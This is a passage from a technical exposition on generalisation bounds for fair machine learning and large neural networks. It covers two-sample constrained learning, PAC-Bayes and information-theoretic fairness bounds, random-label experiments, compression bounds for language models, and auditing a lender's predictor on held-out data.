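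The method reduces the dependence on H as follows:

1. Fix a finite grid of multipliers.
2. For each point on the grid, use the training half to find the predictor with the lowest Lagrangian.
3. Use the validation half only to decide which of these predictors to mix, and in what proportions.

The validation half is independent of the list of predictors, so the union bound for a finite class applies, and mixing adds nothing to it. With k constraints, n validation examples, losses in [0,1] and an optimisation tolerance of e, every constraint's validation average is within

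√( ( k · ln(10/e) + ln(2k/δ) ) / 2n )

of its population average. For k = 2, n = 5,000, e = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this is 0.043, whether H contains ten-feature rules or networks with a billion weights.

Small groups remain a problem. Expressing a 2 per cent minority's approval rate as an average over everyone requires dividing by 0.02, which increases the range of the loss to about 50 and raises the bound to about 2.6. Applying the union bound directly to the 100 minority borrowers in the validation half gives a smaller but still weak bound of about 0.36.

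The complexity of H also still matters for accuracy. Write G for the uniform error on the training half, which includes this complexity, and G′ for the validation error above. The algorithm gives weights that sum to 1 to the loss and the constraints. If w is the average weight on the loss, then, ignoring optimisation error, the excess loss is at most (2G + G′)/w. If some predictor satisfies every constraint with margin ζ and losses lie in [0,1], then

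w ≥ ( ζ − 2G − G′ ) / ( ζ + 1 )

With a margin of 0.05 and G′ = 0.043, this guarantees a positive w only if G is below 0.0035. But the lender need not rely on this bound, because it can observe w when the algorithm finishes. A complex H may prevent the algorithm from meeting the limits on the validation half, but it does not affect whether predictors that meet them there also roughly meet them in the population.

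The result is again a mixture. Cotter and colleagues shrink it with a linear program that finds the best mixture of the stored predictors. With k constraints, this mixture needs at most k + 1 predictors. To guarantee the original limit, a lender would have to tighten the sample constraint as well. *Calibrated Data-Dependent Constraints with Exact Satisfaction Guarantees* (Xue, Sun and Yurochkin, 2022) adjusts the constraint so that the population version holds with a probability the user chooses.

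Cotter and colleagues tested simpler algorithms without these guarantees and averaged the results over 100 random splits of each dataset. The one-sample version used all the training data for both the predictor and the multipliers. The table gives error rates and the largest constraint violation on test data for their main algorithm. A negative violation means that the predictor stayed strictly within every limit.

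| Dataset | Error, one sample | Violation, one sample | Error, two samples | Violation, two samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communities and Crime | 0.173 | 0.022 | 0.199 | −0.008 |
| Business matching | 0.222 | 0.073 | 0.221 | 0.072 |
| Adult | 0.156 | 0.011 | 0.169 | 0.005 |
| COMPAS | 0.353 | 0.038 | 0.378 | 0.004 |

On three of the datasets, splitting the data reduced the violation but raised the error rate by 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points. Part of this increase probably comes from fitting the predictor to half as many examples. The Adult and COMPAS experiments used networks larger than the task required, because larger networks overfit and make the benefit of splitting easier to see. In simulations, too, splitting helped most for the largest networks.

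Using two samples instead of one made almost no difference on the fourth dataset, a Google task of deciding whether two descriptions refer to the same business. The task has 19 constraints, including a minimum recall for each of 16 countries. With 5,780 validation examples, the formula above gives an error of 0.11, even before allowing for the smaller number of examples from each country. Both versions also violated some constraints on the data used to set the multipliers, by 0.026 with one sample and 0.040 with two, so sampling error explains only part of the violations on the test data.

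## How large are the fairness gaps measured on real data?

For simple models trained on thousands of records, unfairness on new data is often within a few percentage points of its training value. It can be more than 40 points above the training value for networks that fit every training label. Some computed bounds come close to the unfairness measured on large datasets, but a lender can usually learn more about a finished predictor by testing it on fresh data.

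### Three fairness penalties on COMPAS

In *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Laakom, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained neural networks on up to 2,500 COMPAS records. They compared ordinary ERM with three penalties designed to make scores independent of sex. DiffDP penalises the difference between the two groups' average scores, HSIC penalises a kernel measure of dependence, and Prejudice Remover penalises mutual information. For each sample size m, they drew 21 sets of 2m records and split each into training and test halves in 50 random ways, giving 1,050 training runs.

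All four methods were less fair on the test half than on the training half, especially when m was small. Some penalties made this gap slightly smaller than ERM's, but others made it larger, sometimes twice as large. An increase is unsurprising because a penalty fits the noise in the training sample's group difference, which ERM does not use.

The table gives the average difference between men's and women's scores on test data. In the balanced versions, each training batch was half men and half women.

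| Method | 250 examples | 1,000 examples | 2,500 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffDP | 0.056 | 0.035 | 0.026 |
| DiffDP, balanced | 0.042 | 0.009 | 0.003 |
| HSIC | 0.101 | 0.101 | 0.098 |
| HSIC, balanced | 0.059 | 0.022 | 0.008 |
| Prejudice Remover | 0.128 | 0.138 | 0.136 |
| Prejudice Remover, balanced | 0.106 | 0.125 | 0.126 |

Without balancing, only DiffDP improved much with more data. Overfitting should shrink as the sample grows, so most of the unfairness under HSIC and Prejudice Remover was probably present in training too. Balancing helped DiffDP and HSIC a lot but Prejudice Remover very little.

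Part of the measured gap is noise in the test half, because the absolute difference between two sample averages is positive even when the true averages are equal. About 80 per cent of the COMPAS defendants are men. With that split, and if scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, a perfectly fair predictor would have an average measured gap of 0.025 on 250 people and 0.008 on 2,500.

### Bounds from mutual information

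A learner that ignores its sample cannot overfit to it. Information-theoretic bounds make this quantitative through the mutual information I between the sample and the learned predictor, which is zero when the two are independent. For any function g of the predictor and the sample, and any s > 0,

s · E[g] ≤ I + ln E′[exp(s · g)]

where E′ is the expectation if the predictor were independent of the sample. Let g be the predictor's expected unfairness on a new sample minus its unfairness on the training sample. If the two groups have m₀ and m₁ members, changing one person's features moves the difference in average scores by at most 1/m₀ or 1/m₁. The proof of McDiarmid's inequality then bounds the last term by s²(1/m₀ + 1/m₁)/8, and choosing the best s gives

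expected gap ≤ √( (1/m₀ + 1/m₁) · I / 2 )

A learner that chooses among 1,000 predictors has I ≤ ln 1,000. With 200 minority borrowers and 9,800 others, its expected gap is at most 0.13. Laakom and colleagues' first theorem allows the group sizes to vary at random, but its bound is about seven times as large for these groups and twice as large for groups of equal size.

For their computable bound, Theorem 5, 2m records are arranged in pairs, and a coin toss decides which member of each pair goes into the training half. Because mutual information is very hard to estimate for a network with many weights, the bound uses only the information that the difference in unfairness between the halves gives about one of these tosses. On COMPAS and Adult, the bound stayed above the measured gap, and on COMPAS it increased almost linearly with the gap.

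However, Theorem 5 does not hold for every learner. Suppose a learner scores everyone in its training set 0.5, and scores anybody else 1 or 0 according to their group. The group difference is 0 in training and 1 on new people, however large the sample. But with 10,000 training examples and equal groups, the theorem would limit the gap to 0.05, because one coin carries at most ln 2 nats of information. The error is that the proof treats the predictor as independent of all the coins, while the bound accounts for its dependence on only one. The computed values therefore tracked the gap in these experiments but do not guarantee a limit on it. Computing them also requires test records, which one could use to measure the gap directly.

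### A learner that minimises its own bound

PAC-Bayes bounds, which we met for pairwise learning, also exist for fairness. Here ρ is the data-dependent distribution over predictors, and π is the fixed one, called the prior. In Bastian, Leblanc and colleagues (2026), in *PAC-Bayesian Generalization Guarantees for Fairness on Stochastic and Deterministic Classifiers*, the bound covers any fairness measure that is a difference between two groups' average losses. They assume independent records and two groups. For a group with n members in the sample, with probability at least 1 − δ,

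kl( sample rate ‖ true rate ) ≤ ( KL(ρ‖π) + ln(2√n/δ) ) / n

where kl is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two coins with those probabilities of heads. This gives an upper and a lower limit on each group's true rate, and the largest difference that these limits allow is the fairness bound. For 200 minority borrowers and 9,800 others at δ = 0.05, a slightly looser version adds 0.15 to the sample unfairness even if ρ = π, and 0.20 if KL(ρ‖π) = 5.

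The rate here is for a classifier that draws a new predictor from ρ for each decision, and such a classifier can look fair when none of its members is. If one predictor approves only men and another approves only women, an even mixture approves half of each. Bastian and colleagues therefore also bound the weighted majority vote, which always makes the same decision for the same person. Let e be the vote's error rate, a the average weight of mistaken predictors when the vote is right, and b the same average when the vote is wrong. The mixture's error rate is be + a(1 − e), so

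e = (mixture's error rate − a) / (b − a)

The weights themselves limit a and b, so bounds on the mixture become bounds on the vote. The same step works for approval rates.

The learner combines simple rules that each compare one feature with a fixed cut-off. It uses gradient descent to minimise

(1 − λ) · (bound on the error rate) + λ · (bound on unfairness)

The PAC-Bayes bound holds for every ρ at once, so the learner may optimise it on the same data. For the majority vote, the learner then adjusts the weights further, for example by setting the smallest to zero, as long as the bound keeps improving.

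The table shows the results for majority votes under demographic parity, in percentage points, averaged over five runs with a fifth of the data used for testing. MEPS is a survey of medical expenditure.

| Dataset and groups | Records | Test error | Error bound | Test unfairness | Unfairness bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 48,842 | 20.3 | 21.5 | 3.8 | 5.3 |
| Adult, race | 48,842 | 20.3 | 21.5 | 1.5 | 4.1 |
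| COMPAS, sex | 5,278 | 36.3 | 40.3 | 14.9 | 24.2 |
| COMPAS, race | 5,278 | 36.3 | 40.3 | 17.0 | 27.1 |
| German credit, sex | 1,000 | 29.4 | 37.0 | 2.9 | 9.9 |
| German credit, age | 1,000 | 29.4 | 37.0 | 3.9 | 19.2 |
| MEPS, sex | 15,839 | 15.1 | 21.9 | 4.5 | 39.8 |
| MEPS, race | 15,839 | 15.1 | 21.5 | 6.3 | 38.9 |

The unfairness bounds, which need no test data, are within 3 points of the test values on Adult but more than 30 points above them on MEPS. Bastian and colleagues suspect that the weight adjustments work poorly with the 41 features in MEPS.

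A tight fairness bound is of little use if the predictor barely works. On German credit, the learned vote was hardly more accurate than approving everyone, which would be wrong 30 per cent of the time. On Adult, the randomised classifier with the best fairness bound for sex had a test error of 42.6 per cent, whereas predicting a low income for everyone gives 24 per cent. The experimenters chose λ by the fairness bound alone, which favours classifiers like this.

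### When a network fits every training label

Equalised odds limits the differences in error rates between groups. A network that classifies every training example correctly has an error rate of zero in every group, so it satisfies the constraint, and the penalty is zero and does not change the network. The network may still misclassify 5 per cent of new applicants from one group and 45 per cent from another.

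Veldanda, Brugere and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness via In-Processing in the Over-parameterized Regime*, observed this on CelebA, a set of 202,599 photographs of celebrities. They trained networks of several widths to predict whether a person was blond, using a penalty called MinDiff to discourage differences between men and women in the share of blond people the network missed. Only 6 per cent of the blond people were men. Networks of width 11 or more could fit all the training labels.

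In a network large enough to do so, the training loss and the training difference both reached zero after about 20,000 of 48,000 steps, and optimisation stopped there. The test results, averaged over ten runs, were very different:

| Width | Missed-blond difference without MinDiff | With the strongest MinDiff penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 48.8 points | 37.1 points |
| 9 | 44.8 points | 42.4 points |
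| 19 | 44.0 points | 41.3 points |
| 64 | 42.5 points | 41.6 points |

The network's training error on blond men was misleading because training had fitted the network to those same men. Sampling error alone cannot explain a gap of 40 points. The training set had about 1,500 blond men, so for a network fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality would put the training error rate within 4 points of the true error rate.

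Demographic parity does not have this problem. On Adult, 30 per cent of men and 11 per cent of women have high incomes, so a network that fits every training label still has a gap of 19 points for a penalty to reduce.

One remedy is to stop the network from fitting all the training data. Veldanda and colleagues tried early stopping, which ends training when the loss on separate data starts to rise, and flooding, which reverses the gradient whenever the training loss falls below a set level. They chose a cut-off for each sex so that the difference was at most 10 points, and compared error rates. At width 64, the error rate was 6.1 per cent with the strongest MinDiff penalty alone and 5.8 per cent without MinDiff. Adding either early stopping or flooding to the penalty lowered the error rate to 4.7 per cent. With early stopping, a stronger penalty also gave a lower error rate, which suggests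 that the penalty had started to work. The best remedy varied, and flooding helped little on a second dataset, which consisted of bird photographs.

Cherepanova, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *Technical Challenges for Training Fair Neural Networks*, had described the mechanism earlier, but their best-known numbers are weaker evidence for it. They trained a network on chest X-rays to detect five conditions and compared its AUC for men and women. The average difference was 0.002 in training and 0.047 on test data. With an equalised-odds penalty, it was again 0.002 in training but 0.087 on test data. The test set had only 234 images. If a quarter of them showed a given condition and the true AUC was 0.8 for both sexes, the measured values would still differ by about 0.06 on average. On a validation set of about 44,700 images, the difference was 0.007 with or without the penalty. (This may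 be too optimistic, since a random split of images can put the same patient in both sets.)

Their face recognition experiment is more convincing. They changed the training loss to separate women's faces more clearly, and the accuracy gap between men and women fell from 6.3 to 1.4 points on new photographs of people in the training set. On photographs of 1,000 people outside the training set, the same change widened the gap from 4.2 to 8.1 points. The relevant sample size is the number of people rather than the number of photographs.

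*FIFA* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) found that the gap between training and test values on CelebA was more than ten times as large for equalised odds as for the error rate. Its method uses a larger margin for small groups, so training keeps increasing the margin on those examples after the network has classified them correctly.

Simpler models usually cannot fit every label, and their gaps are smaller. *Equal Improvability* (2022) found no overfitting with three penalties that equalise rejected applicants' chances of improving enough to be accepted. In the experiments by Agarwal and colleagues and by Cotter and colleagues, the constraints also held approximately on test data.

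Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022) proved in *Malign Overfitting* that fitting all the labels can even make fairness unattainable for linear classifiers. In their model, a core feature predicts the label equally well in both groups, while a spurious feature's relation to the label depends on the group. Each example also has Gaussian noise in a very large number of dimensions. Equalised odds requires a classifier to ignore the spurious feature. But to fit every noisy example with a positive margin, a learner has to build its weights from those examples, so the weights also include the spurious feature.

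For suitable feature strengths, any learner that fits the sample this way has at least a 99 per cent chance of an error rate of 1/2 or more in some possible group. A two-stage algorithm that leaves some labels unfitted brings the error rate in every group below any chosen level. Fair classifiers that fit all the labels exist in this model, but no algorithm can reliably find them from the sample. The theorem relies on feature strengths chosen to produce this result, so it does not show how often real data behaves this way.

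### What each bound depends on

A Rademacher bound depends on the class and the inputs, so if a class of networks can fit any labels on the sample, the bound is vacuous even for a network trained for only ten steps, with or without fairness constraints. An information-theoretic bound depends on how much the learned predictor varies with the sample, so it could be small after ten steps. But it usually limits only the average gap over many samples, and estimating it may require retraining the network many times. A PAC-Bayes bound holds with high probability for the lender's own sample and depends on how far ρ moves from the prior. It can cover a very large class if learning does not require moving ρ far.

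All three are still weak for small groups, such as our lender's 200 minority borrowers.

### Auditing on fresh data

A lender can test a finished predictor on people whose records were not used in training. Hoeffding's inequality then applies, as it did to the scorecard bought from another company.

Suppose the audit covers 10,000 new applicants, 500 of them from a minority, and the predictor approves 300 of the 500. At the 95 per cent confidence level, Hoeffding's inequality puts the minority's true approval rate within 0.061 of 0.60. If the same 500 people had been used to choose among all ten-feature approval rules, the VC bound would allow an error of 0.52. The usual normal approximation gives a narrower interval than Hoeffding's:

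0.60 ± 1.96 · √(0.6 · 0.4 / 500) = 0.60 ± 0.043

If the predictor approves 68 per cent of the other 9,500 applicants, the difference in approval rates is 0.08, with an interval from 0.036 to 0.124. The audit shows that the rates differ, but not whether the difference exceeds a limit of 0.05. Determining that would take about 1,100 minority applicants if the rates stayed the same. To check equalised odds, the lender also has to learn who repays. If 50 of the 500 minority applicants default and the predictor approves half of those 50, the margin of error for their approval rate is 0.14.

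An audit also works well for fairness between individuals. The 500 people form 250 disjoint pairs. If none of these pairs violates the metric-fairness condition, we can be 95 per cent confident that at most 1.2 per cent of pairs in the population violate it at the same tolerance γ. The uniform bound for linear predictors was much weaker, even with 5,000 pairs.

These intervals hold for one predictor and one use of the sample. Auditing 100 predictors that were all fixed beforehand widens the Hoeffding margin from 0.061 to 0.091. If the lender instead keeps retraining until a predictor passes, later predictors depend on the audit sample, and the calculation no longer applies. Cherepanova and colleagues trained networks with a fairness penalty on held-out data. The penalty did not improve fairness on the test set, which they attribute partly to overfitting the held-out data. The two-dataset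 method limits this problem by using the second sample only to choose among a finite list of predictors.

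## Does uniform convergence explain why large neural networks generalise?

Uniform convergence does not by itself explain why large neural networks generalise. Large networks can fit random labels, so the Rademacher bound for the whole class is vacuous. In some examples, every two-sided uniform bound is vacuous even if it covers only the predictors that training produces. Uniform convergence can still explain part of the generalisation gap when we apply it to a simplified version of the network, and compression gives informative bounds for some language models. None of these approaches gives a lender with 10,000 loans a useful guarantee for a large network, but a held-out sample can.

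### Networks that fit random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained standard networks on CIFAR10, which has 50,000 training photographs in ten categories. They then replaced every label with a random one and trained the same networks again with the same settings. The table gives accuracy in per cent for networks trained without explicit regularisation.

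| Network | Weights | Test, true labels | Training, random labels | Test, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.8 | 100.0 | 9.8 |
| AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.1 | 99.8 | 9.9 |
| Three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 52.4 | 100.0 | 10.5 |
| One hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 50.5 | 99.3 | 10.6 |

Random labels increased training time by only a small constant factor. On ImageNet, a larger network fitted 95 per cent of about a million random labels from 1,000 categories, and about 90 per cent with explicit regularisation.

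For yes-or-no predictors with an error rate of 0.7 per cent on random labels, R̂(H) is about 0.99, and the bound on the gap exceeds 1 once we add the sampling term. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) notes that nobody can compute the supremum exactly for a large network, and proposes an empirical substitute that also uses random labels. But we don't need the exact value to show that the bound is vacuous, because a network that fits the random labels is enough.

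Zhang and colleagues also prove that a two-layer ReLU network with 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n distinct inputs with d features. The idea is to choose a direction a in which the inputs all have different projections ⟨a, x⟩, and sort them by projection. The network is

h(x) = Σⱼ vⱼ · max( ⟨a, x⟩ − bⱼ, 0 )

with each cut-off bⱼ just below the j-th projection. Neuron j then outputs 0 on the first j − 1 inputs, so we can choose v₁ to fit the first label, v₂ to fit the second without disturbing the first, and so on. For CIFAR10 this takes 103,072 weights, fewer than a tenth as many as the smallest network in the table.

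The experiment rules out, as explanations, Rademacher complexity and any other bound that depends only on the class and the inputs. The small Inception network had a gap of about 90 percentage points on random labels and 14 on true ones. Such a bound has the same value in both cases, so it must be at least about 90 points even for the true labels. A tighter bound must use the labels or the training algorithm, for example by covering only the networks that training reaches on real data.

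### Accurate predictors with a vacuous uniform bound

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, showed that even this restriction can fail. Their simplest example is a linear classifier. Each input has a short part x₁, which contains the signal, and a long part x₂, which is noise. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and

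x₁ = 2y·u, where u is a fixed vector of length 1/√m

x₂ = Gaussian noise in D dimensions, with variance 32/D in each

Starting from zero weights, the algorithm takes one gradient step to increase y·h(x) on every training example. The learned weights are therefore w₁ = 2m·u on the signal and w₂ = Σ yᵢx₂ᵢ on the noise.

The margin y·h(x) is positive when the classifier is right. The signal adds 4 to the margin of every example. On a new example, the noise adds a random amount with mean 0 and standard deviation 32√(m/D). With m = 10,000 and D = 10.24 million, the standard deviation is 1, so the classifier errs on about 3 new examples in 100,000. On a training example, w₂ contains that example's own noise, which adds about 32, so its margin is about 36.

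Suppose we flip the sign of the noise in every training example but keep the signal and the label. The margins become about 4 − 32 = −28, so the classifier gets every example in the new sample wrong. Gaussian noise is symmetric, so the new sample is exactly as likely as the original.

Suppose we discard any set of samples with total probability up to 1/4 and keep only the classifiers that the algorithm learns from the rest. With probability at least 1/2, a sample and its twin both remain. For some such pair, the classifier learned from one has a true error rate near 0 but misclassifies every point in the other. The uniform gap is therefore nearly 1, even though we can choose the class so that every classifier in it is accurate.

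This failure concerns classifiers whose sample error is higher than their true error. ERM can be misled only by classifiers whose sample error is lower than their true error, and since no true error rate in this class is above about 0.00003, the difference in that direction can't be larger than that. Nagarajan and Kolter accept that their theorem does not cover purely one-sided bounds, but point out that the existing techniques are two-sided. For example, 2R(F) bounds the expected largest gap in both directions, and here it must be at least about 1. The formula for linear predictors gives a similar result. The learned weights have length about 6√m, the inputs have length about 5.7, and a ramp that reaches 0 at a margin of 36 has slope 1/36, so the bound on the gap is 1.9 at any sample size.

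Nagarajan and Kolter found the same behaviour in a trained network. They trained a ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units to classify points drawn from two concentric spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.1. Its test error fell roughly as 1/√m. They then moved each training point to the other sphere and changed its label to match. The network misclassified every moved point, even when there were about 60,000. They conjecture that training finds a boundary that is simple on a large scale but has tiny distortions around the training points.

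Their experiments on handwritten digits also cast doubt on norm-based bounds. For five-layer networks trained on one example at a time, test error fell as m^(−0.43), where m is the number of training examples. Two published bounds grew at least as fast as m^0.68, because the weights moved further with more data. Doubling the sample reduced the error by about a quarter but raised the bounds by at least 60 per cent. The bounds behaved better with larger batches, and the theoretical results do not rule out that such bounds could work with explicit regularisation.

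### Replacing the predictor with a surrogate

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, reply that uniform convergence need not apply to the learned predictor ĥ directly. They compare ĥ with a surrogate q, which follows ĥ closely but depends less on the sample:

L(ĥ) − L̂(ĥ) = [ L(ĥ) − L(q) ] + [ L(q) − L̂(q) ] + [ L̂(q) − L̂(ĥ) ]

Only the middle bracket needs uniform convergence, over the class of possible surrogates. Other arguments have to bound the rest.

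Their artificial example has inputs of 2d yes-or-no features. The learner is right everywhere except on inputs that are missing from the sample but whose exact opposites are in it. With 100 features and 1,000 examples, it errs on at most 1,000 of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible inputs. But a classifier learned from the opposite of every training input would get the whole sample wrong, so uniform convergence fails as before. The surrogate forgets the first k features of each training example and redraws them at random for each prediction. It has the same expected true error as ĥ, and the bound on the expected gap is

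(n − 1)/2^(2d) + 2√(ln 2) · √( n·((2d − k)·n + 1) ) / 2^k

For 100 features and n = 1,000, forgetting 20 features gives a bound of 0.014, and forgetting 30 gives 0.00001.

Negrea and colleagues also study linear regression with more features than examples, where the learner picks the shortest weight vector that fits every noisy label. This vector has an empirical loss of 0, but its true loss can approach the noise variance σ², the lowest possible. They prove that uniform convergence fails for any class that contains the learned predictor with probability above 2/3. Their surrogate is the shortest weight vector that fits the labels with the noise removed. Under suitable conditions on the inputs, which they had to strengthen in a correction, the first two brackets tend to 0 and the last to σ².

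This explains good performance but does not certify it. A lender cannot remove the noise from its labels, so it cannot compute this surrogate or check how close the surrogate is to the learned predictor.

### Predictors that fit the sample

One can also limit the supremum to predictors that fit the sample well. For a finite class, a predictor with a true error rate above ε gets all m examples right with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, so by the union bound every predictor that makes no mistakes on the sample has, with probability at least 1 − δ,

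L(h) ≤ ( ln|H| + ln(1/δ) ) / m

For a million scorecards and 3,501 loans, this is 0.005 at δ = 0.05, compared with a uniform gap of 0.05. The restriction is not enough for large networks, because a class that can produce any labels also contains networks that fit the sample and fail on all other data. It needs another limit as well, such as one on the weights.

Limiting both the length of the weights and their average margin works in Nagarajan and Kolter's linear example. The average margin of any weights w on the sample is ⟨w, ŵ⟩/m, where ŵ are the learned weights. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, ŵ has a higher average margin than any other weights of the same length or shorter. All weights no longer than ŵ whose average margin is within 1 per cent of the best are close enough to ŵ that, with m = 10,000 and D = 10.24 million, none has a true error rate above about 1.5 per cent. This excludes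 the classifier learned from the twin sample, which has an average margin of −28. The calculation requires knowing how the data are generated, and a lender does not know this.

### Compression bounds for language models

If a network still works after compression, we can use the length of its compressed file as a measure of complexity. Fix a code in advance that describes each predictor h by c(h) bits, such that no description is the beginning of another. The numbers 2^(−c(h)) then add up to at most 1. We give h a failure probability of δ · 2^(−c(h)) in Hoeffding's inequality, and the union bound shows that with probability at least 1 − δ, for every h at once,

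L(h) ≤ L̂(h) + √( (c(h)·ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2m )

This is still uniform convergence, but predictors with shorter descriptions get tighter bounds.

*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) gave the first informative bounds for language models, including models with over 800 million weights. It treated each document as one example, and document-level bounds required so much compression that the models produced ungrammatical text. Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, instead use tokens as examples. Tokens are the words or word fragments that a model predicts one at a time. Because tokens in a document are not independent, the paper compares the loss on each token with its expected value given the preceding text. Each difference has mean zero given that text, so the step-by-step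 argument behind McDiarmid's inequality applies.

They compressed existing models by storing each weight with a few bits. The table gives their upper bounds on how often each model's most likely next token is wrong and on its average loss in bits per token.

| Model | Error bound | Loss bound | Loss from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2, 124 million weights | 74.8% | 7.6 | 15.6 |
| GPT2, 774 million | 89.5% | 10.5 | 15.6 |
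| LLaMA2, 7 billion | 47.5% | 4.3 | 15.0 |
| LLaMA2, 70 billion | 58.3% | 6.4 | 15.0 |

The LLaMA2 bounds use a dataset of 1.2 trillion tokens. At 2 bits per weight, the 7-billion-parameter model takes up about 14 billion bits, which adds roughly 6 percentage points to the error bound. The 70-billion-parameter model adds about 20 points, so its bound is looser even though it is the better model.

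The bounds cover new continuations of the contexts in the dataset, but not new contexts. Lotfi and colleagues argue that the bounds are still informative because most contexts have many plausible continuations. In a comparison of GPT2 models, an estimate of the bounded quantity had a correlation of 97.9 per cent with accuracy on other tasks.

Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, reduce the main complexity term by accounting for the variance of the loss. Let C be the compressed size per training token, measured in nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). The earlier bound grows as √C, while the main term in their bound is C times the loss from random guessing. They consider models trained on about 20 tokens per weight, which makes the best use of a fixed amount of compute. At 3 bits per weight, C is about 1/9, and their typical bound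 on the gap is 1.8 nats per token.

With a training loss of about 2 nats, a model gives the correct token a typical probability of 14 per cent. The guaranteed loss of 3.8 nats corresponds to a probability of 2 per cent, compared with 0.002 per cent from guessing among 50,000 tokens. The bound also improves with scale, because the training loss, its variance and the error from compression all shrink. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that they do not explain why larger models are easier to compress.

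Compression is much less promising for our lender. To guarantee a gap of at most 0.05 with 10,000 loans, the lender would have to describe its predictor in 68 bits. To guarantee a gap of even 0.2 for an average over 200 minority borrowers, it would have to describe the predictor in only about 19 bits.

Researchers still disagree about whether uniform convergence explains why large neural networks generalise. *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning* (2026) calls bounds based on VC dimension, Rademacher complexity and weight norms vacuous at practical scale. Ebtekar and colleagues cite evidence on both sides, including the compression results, and say it is unclear whether such explanations apply to practical networks.

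### Limits on tight bounds

*Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2023) proves that when the hypothesis class is large relative to the sample, no formula that uses only the class, the sample and the learned predictor can always give a tight generalisation bound.

Suppose there are d equally common types of applicant, the class contains every rule for labelling them, and we pick the true rule at random. The sample has d/2 examples. One learner ignores the sample and outputs a rule that happens to be the true one, so its error is zero. Another picks at random from the rules that fit the sample. On average it mislabels half of the types it has not seen, so its error rate is at least 1/4. In both cases, an observer sees a sample and a random rule that fits it, with the same probabilities, so no formula based on what the observer sees can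 be within 1/8 of both error rates. Gastpar and colleagues show that any such formula fails either for about half of all combinations of learner and population in this setting or for the simple learners that happen to be right.

Knowing the learning algorithm helps in estimating its error rate, but it is not always enough. One example is learning labels that record whether the number of 1s in a hidden set of input positions is odd. Any two different rules of this kind disagree on exactly half of all inputs. A learner with too few examples to identify the rule can favour some of the possible rules. If the true rule is one of these, the learner may find it and make no errors. Otherwise, it may fit the sample and still be wrong on half of all inputs. For the learners that Gastpar and colleagues study, every estimate of the error rate has some rule for which it is off by at least 1/4 with probability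 at least 14 per cent, even if the estimate uses a full description of the algorithm.

These results do not rule out a tight bound for a particular network on a particular population. Gastpar and colleagues recommend that authors state which populations or algorithms their bounds suit, and acknowledge that others may interpret the theorems differently.

Chatterjee and Zielinski (2022), in *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning*, offer an explanation that depends on both the algorithm and the data. They note that decision trees can also memorise random labels yet work on real data, and that nobody finds this mysterious. A tree gives an example its own branch only when it cannot group it with similar examples. They argue that gradient descent behaves similarly because it averages the gradients of all examples, which makes a change that helps many examples larger than one that helps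 a single example.

In their toy dataset, each of four training examples has its own feature, and all share another feature that also predicts the label. Gradient descent from zero moves the shared feature's weight four times as fast as the others, so it ends at 0.8 and they end at 0.2. The model then predicts −0.8 for a fifth example, whose label is −1. Without the shared feature, the model fits the training labels equally well but predicts 0 for the fifth example. The learner is stable because replacing one training example would change the shared weight little. Zhang and colleagues had rejected uniform stability as an explanation because it doesn't depend on the labels, but this kind of stability does.

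### Which small class?

Even if uniform convergence holds, the learner still needs a class that contains a good predictor. Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate this with functions on the numbers 0 to 18, using arithmetic modulo 19. Suppose we observe f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11. The obvious guess, f₁(x) = x, and the more complicated f₂(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) fit these values equally well, but f₁(0) = 0 and f₂(0) = 9.

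f₁ belongs to the class of straight lines a₁x + a₀, and f₂ belongs to the class of cubics x³ − 4x² + a₁x + a₀. Each class has 361 members, so the union bound gives both the same guarantee, and class size is no reason to prefer f₁. If the truth is f₁, every function in the cubic class is wrong on at least 16 of the 19 inputs, because a cubic equation has at most three solutions here. With enough data, uniform convergence ensures that a learner using the cubic class detects the high error rate, but it does not indicate which class to try instead.

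This follows from a no-free-lunch theorem. If a function has n possible inputs and k possible outputs, and we have seen the outputs for m of the inputs, then k^(n−m) functions fit the data, and equal numbers of them give each possible answer at any unseen input. Every learner therefore needs some prior preference among functions. Experience with earlier problems does not remove this need, because the same counting argument applies to predicting the next problem from the previous ones.

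Compression bounds require the same choice. Any code fixed before seeing the data gives a valid bound, but the bound is small only if the code gives a short description to a predictor that works. Ebtekar and colleagues propose favouring functions that short programs can compute with access to all existing information. They prove that another predictor can do substantially better only if its code contains extra information about the data. The ideal version is not computable, and they say the evidence that modern networks approximate it is preliminary.

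### What this means for a constrained learner

A vacuous bound on a class of networks gives no guarantee about the loss or fairness of any network in the class. Explaining why networks have low average loss would not show that they are fair, because average loss can be low even when the error rate in a small group is high. The face and photograph experiments showed that accuracy can carry over to new data much better than fairness does.

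An audit on a held-out sample does not depend on the class, and the lender can also use one to choose among a few networks. Suppose it trains ten networks with different fairness penalties, then tests them on 10,000 new applicants, 500 of them from a minority. For each network it estimates the overall error rate and each group's approval rate, which makes 30 averages. By Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound, with 95 per cent confidence, every estimated error rate is within 0.019 of its true value and every estimated difference in approval rates is within 0.104. The lender can therefore choose the most accurate network whose estimated difference is at most 0.046 and be confident that the true difference is at most 0.15.

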